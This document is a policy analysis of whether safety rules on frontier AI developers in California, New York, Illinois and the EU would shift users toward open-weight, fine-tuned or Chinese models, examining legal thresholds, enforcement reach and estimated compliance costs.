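# Whether burdens on frontier AI developers would shift use to open-weight and foreign models

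## The argument and the steps it depends on

Governments in the United States and Europe have begun to regulate the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Their laws and bills include requirements such as written safety plans, tests before release and outside audits. One objection to the stricter versions is that they would defeat their own purpose. According to this argument, if rules make the most carefully tested models slower to arrive, more expensive or more limited, people will turn to less-tested alternatives, such as models that anyone can download, altered versions of those models, or Chinese services like DeepSeek. The public would then face more risk as well as the burdens of the rules.

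Parts of this argument appeared in the 2024 fight over California's bill SB 1047 and in the debate over the European Union's AI Act.

### Kinds of model, kinds of burden

An AI model is a program that has learned from data. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called parameters or weights, until the program is good at its task. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Laws usually identify these models by the computing power or money used to train them, or by the developer's revenue.

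Who holds a model's weights matters a great deal to this argument. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights. Users reach the model through the developer's own service or through a licensed host, a company that runs the model on its servers and sells access. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek's R1, publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter them. Nobody can recall a copy once someone has downloaded it. People in the debate often call these models "open source", though that term properly implies more, such as the freedom to study and change the underlying code.

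A modified model is an existing model that someone has changed, often by fine-tuning (training it a little further on new examples). The change may be harmless, like teaching the model legal vocabulary, or it may remove the safeguards that stop the model from helping with harmful requests.

A burden is anything a rule imposes on a developer, and SB 1047 contained several kinds. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) lists what the bill, as passed by both houses, would have required of developers of the largest models. They would have had to protect the models against theft and misuse, publish a redacted safety protocol, and keep the ability to shut down models under their control. Before release, they would have had to assess whether a model could cause a "critical harm" such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure. An outside auditor would have checked their compliance every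 year. Users might never notice the audit, but a shutdown or a decision not to release a model would affect which models they could use.

### The case against SB 1047 and the AI Act

In the summer of 2024, companies, investors and members of Congress sent letters opposing SB 1047 to its author, Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) warned that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that "this is the worst time to be introducing unproven and arbitrary burdens". Midha (2024), a partner at the firm, said in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* that making developers liable for what others did with their models would "drive AI development underground or offshore". In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren, then the committee's senior Democrat, said she expected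 developers to "stop releasing open-source models". The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune (2024) that the bill "will shackle open-source development", because people would hesitate to build on a program that someone else could switch off.

A coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) criticized the bill for selecting models partly by training cost, because the cost of computing falls quickly. One company could train a model above the cost threshold and remain regulated permanently, while a competitor training six months later would "be subject to no regulation at all".

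European complaints are more about products that arrive late or not at all. FII Institute (2026), which has ties to investors, argues that fear of regulatory risk led the largest open-source provider to hold back releases in the EU in 2024 and 2025. It also cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms in which 60 percent reported delayed access to frontier models. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, raises the problem of enforcement. The AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some duties unless they pose a systemic risk, and even the full duties can be enforced only against developers under European jurisdiction.

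*Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, states the fear of China explicitly. It cites a RAND Corporation finding that the global market share of Chinese language models rose from 3 to 13 percent in the two months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. This rise is hard to use as evidence that regulation shifts use to Chinese models, because it followed the release of a cheap and capable model rather than a new rule, and the largest gains came in developing countries, not in the EU.

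Europeans may also favour Chinese models for reasons unrelated to regulation. Küsters, in *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models*, rejects *The Economist*'s case for these models on security grounds, but summarises it as follows: they are almost as good as American ones, much cheaper, and a form of insurance in case the United States cuts Europe off. A company that switches for those reasons would have switched without the AI Act, and only a shift caused by a rule is relevant to the argument.

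### Three predictions that run together

Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reported that opponents of SB 1047 feared it would harm startups, open-source developers and America's lead over China. These complaints mix predictions that need different evidence.

The simplest version of the argument is that developers would leave. Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of the AI company Nous Research, signed an *Open Letter* asking for a veto and added that the company had begun moving its corporate offices out of California. Such moves may reduce California's tax receipts, but they change little for users, since a company that moves from San Francisco to Texas can keep serving the same customers with the same model.

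Lofgren's letter and Li's article focus mostly on another prediction, that American developers would publish fewer open-weight models or withhold them from some places. Lofgren had a real example, because Meta had just decided not to release an advanced model in Europe. The a16z letter adds Apple, but the news story it cites ties Apple's delay to the EU's "big tech law", a competition measure, so this example provides little evidence about safety rules.

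The prediction examined here, that users would move to less-tested models, gets surprisingly little attention in the 2024 letters. Lofgren and a16z both describe at length what developers would do, but neither describes users moving to riskier models. One can argue that fewer American releases would lead to riskier use, and substitutes were already available. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (June 2024), an article from the company Answer.AI, rated two downloadable Chinese models, Qwen 2 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, as generally stronger than Llama 3. But the existence of substitutes does not show how many people would switch to them because of a rule.

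Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, come closer to making the connection. Jai Ramaswamy had signed the a16z letter two years earlier. They argue that policymakers' scepticism about open models after 2022, including SB 1047, "likely cast a shadow over open source development", and that this helped China take the lead. They report that 80 percent of developers who build with open-source tools now use Chinese ones. A sceptic might doubt that this figure supports their argument, since it shows which tools developers use but not why. SB 1047 never took effect, so any influence it had must have come through fear of future rules, which is possible but hard to measure. Their account also depends on a lack of American open-weight models. If it is right, the obvious remedy is to exempt open-weight releases, which is compatible with strict rules for closed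 ones.

European officials have also worried, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek*, that DeepSeek's success would tempt other companies to cut corners on safeguards to release similar models quickly. This harm would come from competition between developers and could happen without any rule.

### The opposite prediction

Some opponents of SB 1047 expected it to shift use toward closed models instead. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that IBM and Meta launched, warned that the bill would "increase reliance on proprietary systems". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce feared that it "could hinder use of open-source AI models". Although the a16z letter warns about China, it also has a section arguing that the bill "privileges closed-source models".

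SB 1047 applied to the largest models, whether closed or open-weight, but some of its duties, such as guarding against unsafe modification, are much easier to meet for a developer that keeps its weights private. A closed developer could comply and keep offering its model, while an open-weight developer might stop publishing its weights. Its users would then have to choose between paying for a closed service that monitors misuse and downloading an unmonitored foreign model. Presumably some would do each. The direction of the overall shift depends on how they split and on which kind of model the rule burdens more, and none of these letters offers evidence on the split.

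### The sponsors' reply and the veto

The bill's supporters answered that it would apply to very few developers. At a town hall described in Transformer's *Wiener*, Wiener said the bill concerned only the "absolute largest models", and Ari Kagan, who represented one of its sponsors, spoke of "a very narrow group of developers". Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, another sponsor, wrote in CalMatters' *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point* that for most startups and researchers it would be "business as usual". Bengio (2024), a computer scientist, called the bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation" and said it relied on developers to assess their own risks.

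Wiener also promised amendments for open-weight developers. The shutdown duty would cover only models in the developer's possession, and developers would not be responsible for models that someone else had significantly fine-tuned. In August a16z still disputed that the text limited the shutdown duty in this way. According to Kohler's summary, the version that passed applies the duty only to models that the developer controls, which suggests that the objection was much weaker by September. Accountable AI's *SB 1047*, an independent commentary, complained that many critics ignored the cost thresholds, and judged the more serious concern to be that the bill would discourage open frontier models.

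The sponsors' reply works well as a defence of startups, but less well against the argument that users would switch to other models, and it may even support that argument. A narrow rule spares more developers, which leaves more models outside the rule for users to move to.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, citing the risk from models it did not cover. Newsom (2024) wrote that the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data.

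Newsom's veto message makes a somewhat different point from the argument about users, though readers sometimes confuse the two. His point would hold even if nobody switched models, because a rule that covers only large models misses a dangerous small one. He gave no example of such a model and said only that small models may be dangerous. His point also doesn't favour having no rules, since one could accept it and conclude that the law should cover more. Newsom wrote that California should not wait for a catastrophe. He then convened an expert working group, and Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, which the California State Senate describes as turning the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law.

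### Substitution, and a recent full statement

The worry about substitutes also arises outside AI, and people who work on chemical safety call it regrettable substitution. When manufacturers took bisphenol A out of plastics because of health concerns, some replaced it with bisphenol S, a closely related chemical that scientists had studied much less and that later showed similar hormonal activity in laboratory tests. This pattern requires a substitute that does the same job, is easy to get, and has escaped scrutiny for some reason other than being safe. It doesn't always occur, because buyers may accept the restricted product or do without.

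*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes 2026) is the fullest recent treatment of the idea for AI. Vinicius Santana Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, writes with poorer countries in mind, most of which cannot train their own advanced models. The paper concerns limits on access to open-weight models and does not directly address burdens on closed developers. Gomes argues that when governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, people will probably use AI through informal channels ("shadow AI"), countries will depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand will move to providers outside Western regulation.

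Evidence supports parts of this argument. DeepSeek built R1, a strong alternative, despite American export controls on advanced chips. Controls also lead to evasion, as when a network that the US Justice Department later broke up smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The Hugging Face website had more than two million public models to download by 2025, and existing tools can run compressed versions on consumer hardware. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

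None of this evidence shows anyone leaving a regulated service for a less regulated one. The smugglers were evading a ban on selling hardware. Hugging Face's growth shows that open-weight models are available and popular, but they could be popular for many reasons. The Gartner survey is the most relevant, because it concerns people who get around a restriction, but the prohibited tools may well have included the leading closed services. The migration of demand is therefore Gomes's inference. The paper's conclusion lists "cross-border API substitution" (sending requests to a foreign provider's model instead of a domestic one) among its empirical indicators, but the paper gives no figures for it. Gomes comes closest to the case against burdens on frontier developers in a passing remark about "compliance costs that push users toward ungoverned alternatives", made in a discussion of rules for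 chips and also without data.

Gomes makes a narrower claim than the paper's title might suggest. Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, and argues only that displacement may offset that reduction where no governed alternative exists. Where governments pair restrictions with monitored and subsidised services, Gomes expects a larger share of use to remain auditable.

### The chain

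For burdens on frontier developers to make the public less safe in this way, six things have to be true.

1. The rule misses the alternatives. The law does not cover them, or regulators cannot in practice enforce it against them.
2. The rule's burden reaches users, as a higher price, a later release, a lost feature or more refusals. A cost that the developer absorbs gives nobody a reason to leave.
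3. Users switch because of it. People change models constantly for other reasons, which makes this hard to observe, though the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 offers a partial test.
4. They go to the alternatives, and not to another covered model or to no model at all.
5. The alternatives are less safe with respect to the harms that the rule targets.
6. The loss outweighs the gain. A rule can drive some users away and still reduce total harm, so the answer depends on how many leave, how much worse off they make everyone, and how much safer the rule makes the models that the rest go on using.

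## Which developers and models the laws cover

A user who switches models avoids a law only if that law doesn't cover the new model. The laws that California, New York, Illinois and the EU have passed apply to foreign developers, and none exempts the most powerful open-weight models. They exclude models that took less computing power to train, nearly all modified models, and companies that only host a model someone else trained. Developers in Hangzhou or Beijing may not comply even when the laws cover them.

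The laws identify powerful models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers write these numbers as powers of ten, so 10^26 operations is ten times as many as 10^25. Developers can estimate compute before training because they have to plan and pay for it. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because a developer with better methods can get the same ability from less of it.

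### SB 1047 as passed

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which Newsom vetoed, would have defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing at average cloud prices. Because the bill used market prices and not the company's actual spending, a developer could not have stayed below the dollar threshold by using subsidised chips. From 2027 a state agency would have set the compute threshold, while the dollar threshold would only have risen with inflation.

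The bill defined a developer as any person or company that trained such a model, regardless of where they were based or whether they published the weights. The developer of a Chinese open-weight model of that size would therefore have met the definition.

Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. Below that level, some responsibility would have stayed with the original developer, whose safety protocol had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. The definition of a "covered model derivative" includes copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the definition leaves out cheaper fine-tuned copies, which were not covered models either,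 though the legislature presumably meant to include them.

The closest provision to a rule for hosts would have applied to operators of large computing clusters. They would have had to identify any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut off that customer's machines. A company that ran a downloaded Chinese model for ordinary customers would have had no duties under this provision.

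### Three states, one definition

California's later law is simpler. The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, whatever the cost. The count includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliated companies, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

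Legislators narrowed the bill's scope in response to opponents, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropping models below the compute threshold, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust definitions by regulation. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

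New York and Illinois have adopted nearly the same definitions. The Illinois law, SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, adds annual outside audits for large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Both states' laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a broader test that also counted some distilled models as frontier models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Distillation transfers abilities from a large model to a smaller one, usually by training the small model on the large one's outputs. A distilled model qualified once its developer had spent $5 million on the process, however little compute that took. This clause could have mattered a good deal here, because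 distillation is one way to make a cheap substitute for a leading model. It would still not have covered small firms, since a developer also had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no distillation clause, and neither do the California and Illinois laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment also replaced the compute-based test for large developers with a revenue test.

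The RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, so a developer's nationality doesn't matter. SB 53 has no equivalent sentence, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets all three laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. The laws also cover open-weight releases, because all three define "deploy" to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, as publishing its weights does.

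The laws mostly don't cover companies that modify another developer's model. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or plans to use, more than 10^26 computing operations, and slightly altering a downloaded frontier model takes a tiny fraction of that. The company that alters the model therefore has none of a frontier developer's duties, even though its copy may be just as capable as the original.

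Hosts are not covered either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) states that companies that only use, license, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act. One clause leaves a little doubt, because New York can charge $1,000 a day to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" in the state when the required disclosure statement is missing, and hosts do operate models. The Senate's version of the Illinois law has a similar penalty. But only large frontier developers have to file the statement, and neither text defines a "large frontier model", so a court would probably not apply the penalty to a host.

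Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed the compute threshold of 10^26 operations today, which suggests that many of the leading companies' own models also fall below it. Analysts project that about 30 models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If so, a fixed threshold will cover more of the open-weight and foreign alternatives each year, although training methods that use less compute will let some capable models stay below it.

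Any of the three frontier bills before the US Congress (the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts) would also leave out hosts and small modifiers if it defined a developer as these states do.

### The EU's lower thresholds

The AI Act covers many more models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The company that develops such a model and puts it on the market under its own name, which the Act calls the provider, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

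The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These providers must test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

Under its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission may also designate a model below the compute threshold as systemic if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models (European Commission, 2025). It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. A small distilled model that performed like a leading one could therefore come under the full rules. The three state laws do not allow such designations. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can try to show that the model is not among the most advanced, but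 cannot use its safeguards as grounds for exemption.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether they are based in the Union or in a third country. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the amendments of July 2026 left this wording unchanged. Offering a model through an app, a cloud service or a download counts as placing it on the market.

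Open-weight models get a partial exemption. If a provider releases a model under a genuinely free licence and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information, it does not have to prepare the technical documentation. Such a provider, if foreign, also does not need to appoint a representative in the EU. This saves small projects some trouble, but may leave regulators with nobody in Europe to contact about a foreign model. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory.

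A provider loses the exemption if its model has systemic risk or if the provider makes money from access to the model. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* gives two examples of making money from access, both from the guidelines: a licence that is free for researchers but not for businesses, and a requirement to hand over personal data for purposes other than security.

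### The one-third rule for modified models

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original. It then has to document only its own changes. Often nobody outside the original developer knows how much compute the original training used. When that figure is unknown, Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* gives the threshold as one-third of 10^25 operations if the original model has systemic risk, and one-third of 10^23 if it does not.

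The threshold for becoming a provider by modifying a model is very high. Suppose a firm fine-tunes DeepSeek's V3, the model underlying R1, on 10 million tokens, the word-sized units of text that models process. DeepSeek's technical report gives V3 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of training text. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for the original training and 2.2 × 10^18 for the fine-tuning. The firm would need roughly 500,000 times as many operations to reach one-third of the original training compute and become a provider. The Commission itself expects few current modifications to reach the threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

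The Commission chose this threshold deliberately. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a spokesperson explained that many European businesses adapt existing models, and that those making "a small modification" should not have to carry all of a provider's duties. That seems reasonable for a firm that teaches a model legal vocabulary. But, as Gomes points out, removing a model's safeguards also takes very little compute. The threshold measures how much compute a modifier used, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the result is.

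Lowering the threshold would not fix this, because any figure low enough to catch the removal of safeguards would also catch many harmless projects. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares other approaches. Governments could regulate modifiers directly, perhaps only those likely to create serious risks. They could instead require original developers to guard against dangerous modifications, or rely on liability law and voluntary guidance. The paper favours voluntary guidance combined with some duties on original developers. It would add duties on modifiers if modifiers could still raise risks to an unacceptable level. It acknowledges that original developers cannot predict every modification and might respond by restricting useful ones.

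The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Other parts of the Act may apply to a finished product that uses a modified model.

| Law | Main threshold | Foreign developer with local users | Open-weight release | Modified version | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Covered; no residence requirement | Covered | Modifier covered from 3 × 10^25 operations and above $10 million | Only some duties for large computing clusters |
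| EU AI Act | 10^23 operations; full duties above 10^25 or by designation | Covered | Partly exempt, unless systemic risk or monetised | Modifier covered above one-third of original compute | Not a provider merely by hosting |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Covered, on lawyers' reading | Covered | Modifier covered only if it used 10^26 itself | Not covered |
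| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Covered | Covered | Same as California | Not covered, despite one loosely worded penalty |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Covered | Covered | Same as California | Not covered, despite one loosely worded penalty |

### Three cases

If someone in the EU switches from a closed American service to DeepSeek's own app, the AI Act still applies, because DeepSeek is the provider of the model behind the app. For a model of V3's size, DeepSeek has only the Act's lighter duties unless the Commission designates the model as systemic. The state laws would not cover V3 even if DeepSeek were American, because training it took about a thirtieth of their threshold for computing power.

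DeepSeek would become a frontier developer in New York if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and offered it there. It would also be a large frontier developer if its revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, has revenue far above that threshold.

An American company can download a Chinese open-weight model, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi or Zhipu's GLM, and sell access to it from servers in the United States. American courts could easily enforce rules against the host, but the state laws give it no duties. Moonshot or Zhipu would have duties if the model were large enough. Moonshot's published figures for Kimi K2, a 2025 model with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, imply about 3 × 10^24 operations, again far below the threshold. Even with a larger model, the duties would fall on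 a company in China that cannot see how the host's customers use it. The argument that users can move outside the rules is largely right for this kind of use.

The claim about the small firm with a fine-tuned copy is also correct. The firm does not become a frontier developer under the three states' laws or a model provider under EU law, and SB 1047 would not have made it a developer. The claim does not hold for a copy of a closed model that the firm customised through the original developer's service, because that developer still controls the copy.

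### Coverage on paper and enforcement in practice

Providers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a voluntary code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu are not listed.

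A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the law but can show its compliance in another way, so the Chinese companies' absence doesn't prove that they are breaking it. Meta has not signed either. The Commission did offer signatories some leniency, promising that during the first year it would treat those that had not yet met all their commitments as acting in good faith. Still, the absence of every leading Chinese developer suggests that the EU will have to work harder to get information from them.

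The Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines since August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, August 2026) reported that fines can reach 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. If a provider fails to report that its model has passed the systemic-risk threshold, the Commission can still designate it as a systemic-risk model and fine the provider.

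Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to make them comply. This gives more time to some Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's R1, which came out in January 2025. DeepSeek's app, however, has become simpler to supervise. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that since July 27, 2026 the Commission's AI Office has had sole responsibility for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

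These powers work best against a company that wants to keep its European customers. If the Commission restricted an app or a paid service, the developer would lose users and revenue. An order to withdraw an open-weight model would do much less, because it could only stop new official downloads. CEPS's doubt about enforcing the Act abroad therefore applies more to downloaded models than to DeepSeek's app.

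The American states have weaker enforcement tools. New York can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. The separate penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports, but only large ones face civil penalties for failing to do so. A foreign company with little revenue could therefore ignore the reporting duty without facing those penalties.

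Regulators may also struggle to determine which foreign models the laws cover. Training compute is hard to check from outside, so officials must estimate it when a developer publishes no figure. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider this problem when it recommends changes to the definitions each year. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. The filing duties start in January 2027, and the lists will give an early indication of whether any Chinese developer accepts that the state laws apply to it.

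## How obligations reach users as cost, delay or lost features

A rule gives users a reason to leave a covered model only if it changes something they notice. The rule could raise the model's price, delay its release, make it refuse more requests, or lead the developer to withdraw it from a market. Compliance paperwork costs the largest companies too little to affect their prices much. Refusals matter more. Some security teams have turned to Chinese models because American ones refused their requests, although no law specifically required the safeguards that caused those refusals.

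### Estimates of compliance cost

The available figures are outsiders' estimates, and they mostly concern earlier drafts of the laws. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the strictest version then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, the think tank assumed five extra staff on San Francisco salaries would spend three months on testing, at a cost of €362,500. Outside evaluation would add about €101,000, and documentation and quality management would add €360,000. The total was 1.34 percent of the investment needed to build the model. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the total rose to about €1.4 million, but this was 0.07 percent of an investment of nearly €2 billion.

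The percentages probably make compliance look cheaper than it is, because the investment includes the full price of chips that a developer can reuse for its next model. The amounts in euros are more useful. They cover only work beyond what developers already did and leave out any cost of delay or liability. The Future Society also had a stake in the estimates, since it recommended stricter rules than the negotiators were considering.

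A critic of New York's bill produced figures that are just as small. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025), writing for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, had leading language models estimate from the June 2025 draft of the RAISE Act how many hours a frontier company would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart takes the wide range as a sign that the law's costs are unpredictable, but it may only show that language models estimate compliance hours poorly.

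AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* takes wages of $42.67 an hour for compliance officers and $100.61 an hour for lawyers from an official costing of California privacy rules. At those rates, the first year's hours would cost between $46,000 and $283,000. The draft Rinehart assessed included regular outside audits, which only Illinois now requires among the three states. The final New York law is closer to California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), though it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days.

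*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a much higher estimate, made in 2021, that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17 percent of an AI system's total cost. In 2021 the proposed Act was mainly about high-risk applications, such as software that screens job applicants, and had no separate duties for general-purpose models. The paper also cites compliance costs of up to €400,000 for some types of system, which would be a serious expense for a small product but a tiny one for a frontier model.

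### A worked example

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the three months to September 2026. At that rate it would take in $68 billion a year.

Suppose Anthropic needs 2,810 hours of work in each of California, New York and Illinois, and pays outside lawyers $1,000 an hour for all of it. That comes to $8.4 million. Suppose it also releases five models a year and spends €1.4 million on EU compliance for each, or roughly $8 million a year. Rounding the total of about $16 million up to $20 million leaves a little room for audits.

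$20 million ÷ $68 billion ≈ 0.03 percent

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from the tokens customers use, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), so this percentage is a fair guide to the effect on token prices. If a closed model costs $10 per million tokens, recovering all $20 million from customers would raise the price to about $10.003. If a host sells a comparable open-weight model for $5, the price gap would grow from $5 to $5.003. These prices are illustrative, but the result hardly depends on them. Even if compliance cost ten times as much, the closed model's price would rise by only 3 cents.

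Prices change by far more for commercial reasons than they would to cover the compliance costs in the example, which are $5 million a quarter. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters.

Anthropic might not raise its price in response to a fixed compliance cost. The cost stays the same however many tokens a company sells, so it doesn't change which price earns the most profit. A fixed cost could still raise prices in the long run by discouraging new competitors.

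The effect depends heavily on the developer's size. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, estimate that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year in August. The same $20 million would be 0.05 percent of that. For a company that had just reached the states' $500 million threshold, it would be 4 percent of revenue, enough to affect its prices or plans. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a fixed definition of a frontier model will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. The three states' revenue threshold reduces this problem.

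### Costs that grow with use

Monitoring can raise prices more than paperwork does, because a developer pays for it with every request. Anthropic has published figures for one kind of monitoring, filters that read conversations and block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run the model, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. If computation makes up half of what a customer pays, and the developer passes on the full increase, a price of $10 per million tokens would rise by about $1.19, roughly 400 times the increase from paperwork.

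Anthropic then found a design that needs much less computation. The new system first checks every exchange with a probe, a small program that reads signals the model has already computed while writing its answer. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger filter that uses more computation. The company says the system adds about 1 percent to computation, which would add 5 cents to the $10 price on the same assumptions. It also reports that the new filters resist attacks better than the old ones.

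These measures were voluntary, but they give an idea of what a monitoring rule might cost. They also suggest that lawmakers should avoid prescribing a particular method, because a law requiring the first design would have preserved most of an expense that Anthropic's engineers later removed.

### Late and missing products in Europe

Europeans have had to wait for several AI products, and in the best-known cases the companies or regulators mostly cited laws other than the AI Act.

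| Product | What happened in the EU | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, two months after Google opened it to some 180 other countries and territories | Data protection |
| Meta AI, an assistant | Meta paused the launch in June 2024 and released a text-only version in March 2025 | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence | Reached iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after the United States | Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
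| Llama 3.2 vision models and Llama 4 | Meta's licences of September 2024 and April 2025 excluded developers based in the EU | Mainly data protection |

Bard's delay followed questions from Ireland's data-protection regulator, which oversees many American technology companies in the EU. The regulator also asked Meta to stop its plan to train models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta held back its assistant in response. Apple said that opening its systems to competitors, as the Digital Markets Act requires, could compromise users' privacy and security.

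The Llama case is the most relevant because it concerns the models themselves. In July 2024, Meta announced that it would keep its next multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) out of the EU, and blamed an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. It was specifically concerned about whether data-protection law would let it train on Europeans' data. Under the Llama 3.2 licence, Meta then withheld the vision models from people living in the EU and companies based there. The text-only models remained available, and Europeans could still use finished products that contained the vision models.

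This removed a leading American option for European developers who wanted a downloadable vision model, but left others, including Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen. The case supports part of the argument, since European law did make a widely used American model harder to get. But the model was open-weight and the obstacle was mainly privacy law, so the case is weak evidence on whether safety duties on closed developers would have the same effect.

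The dates also make the AI Act an unlikely main cause. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, after all four of these episodes had begun. A company can hold back a product because of a rule that has not yet taken effect, and Llama 4 appeared only four months before the deadline. Meta's refusal that summer to sign the EU's code of practice, which it attributed to legal uncertainty, is better evidence that the AI Act worried the company. The survey of delayed access that FII Institute cites can't show whether the Act was the main cause unless we know which law caused each delay.

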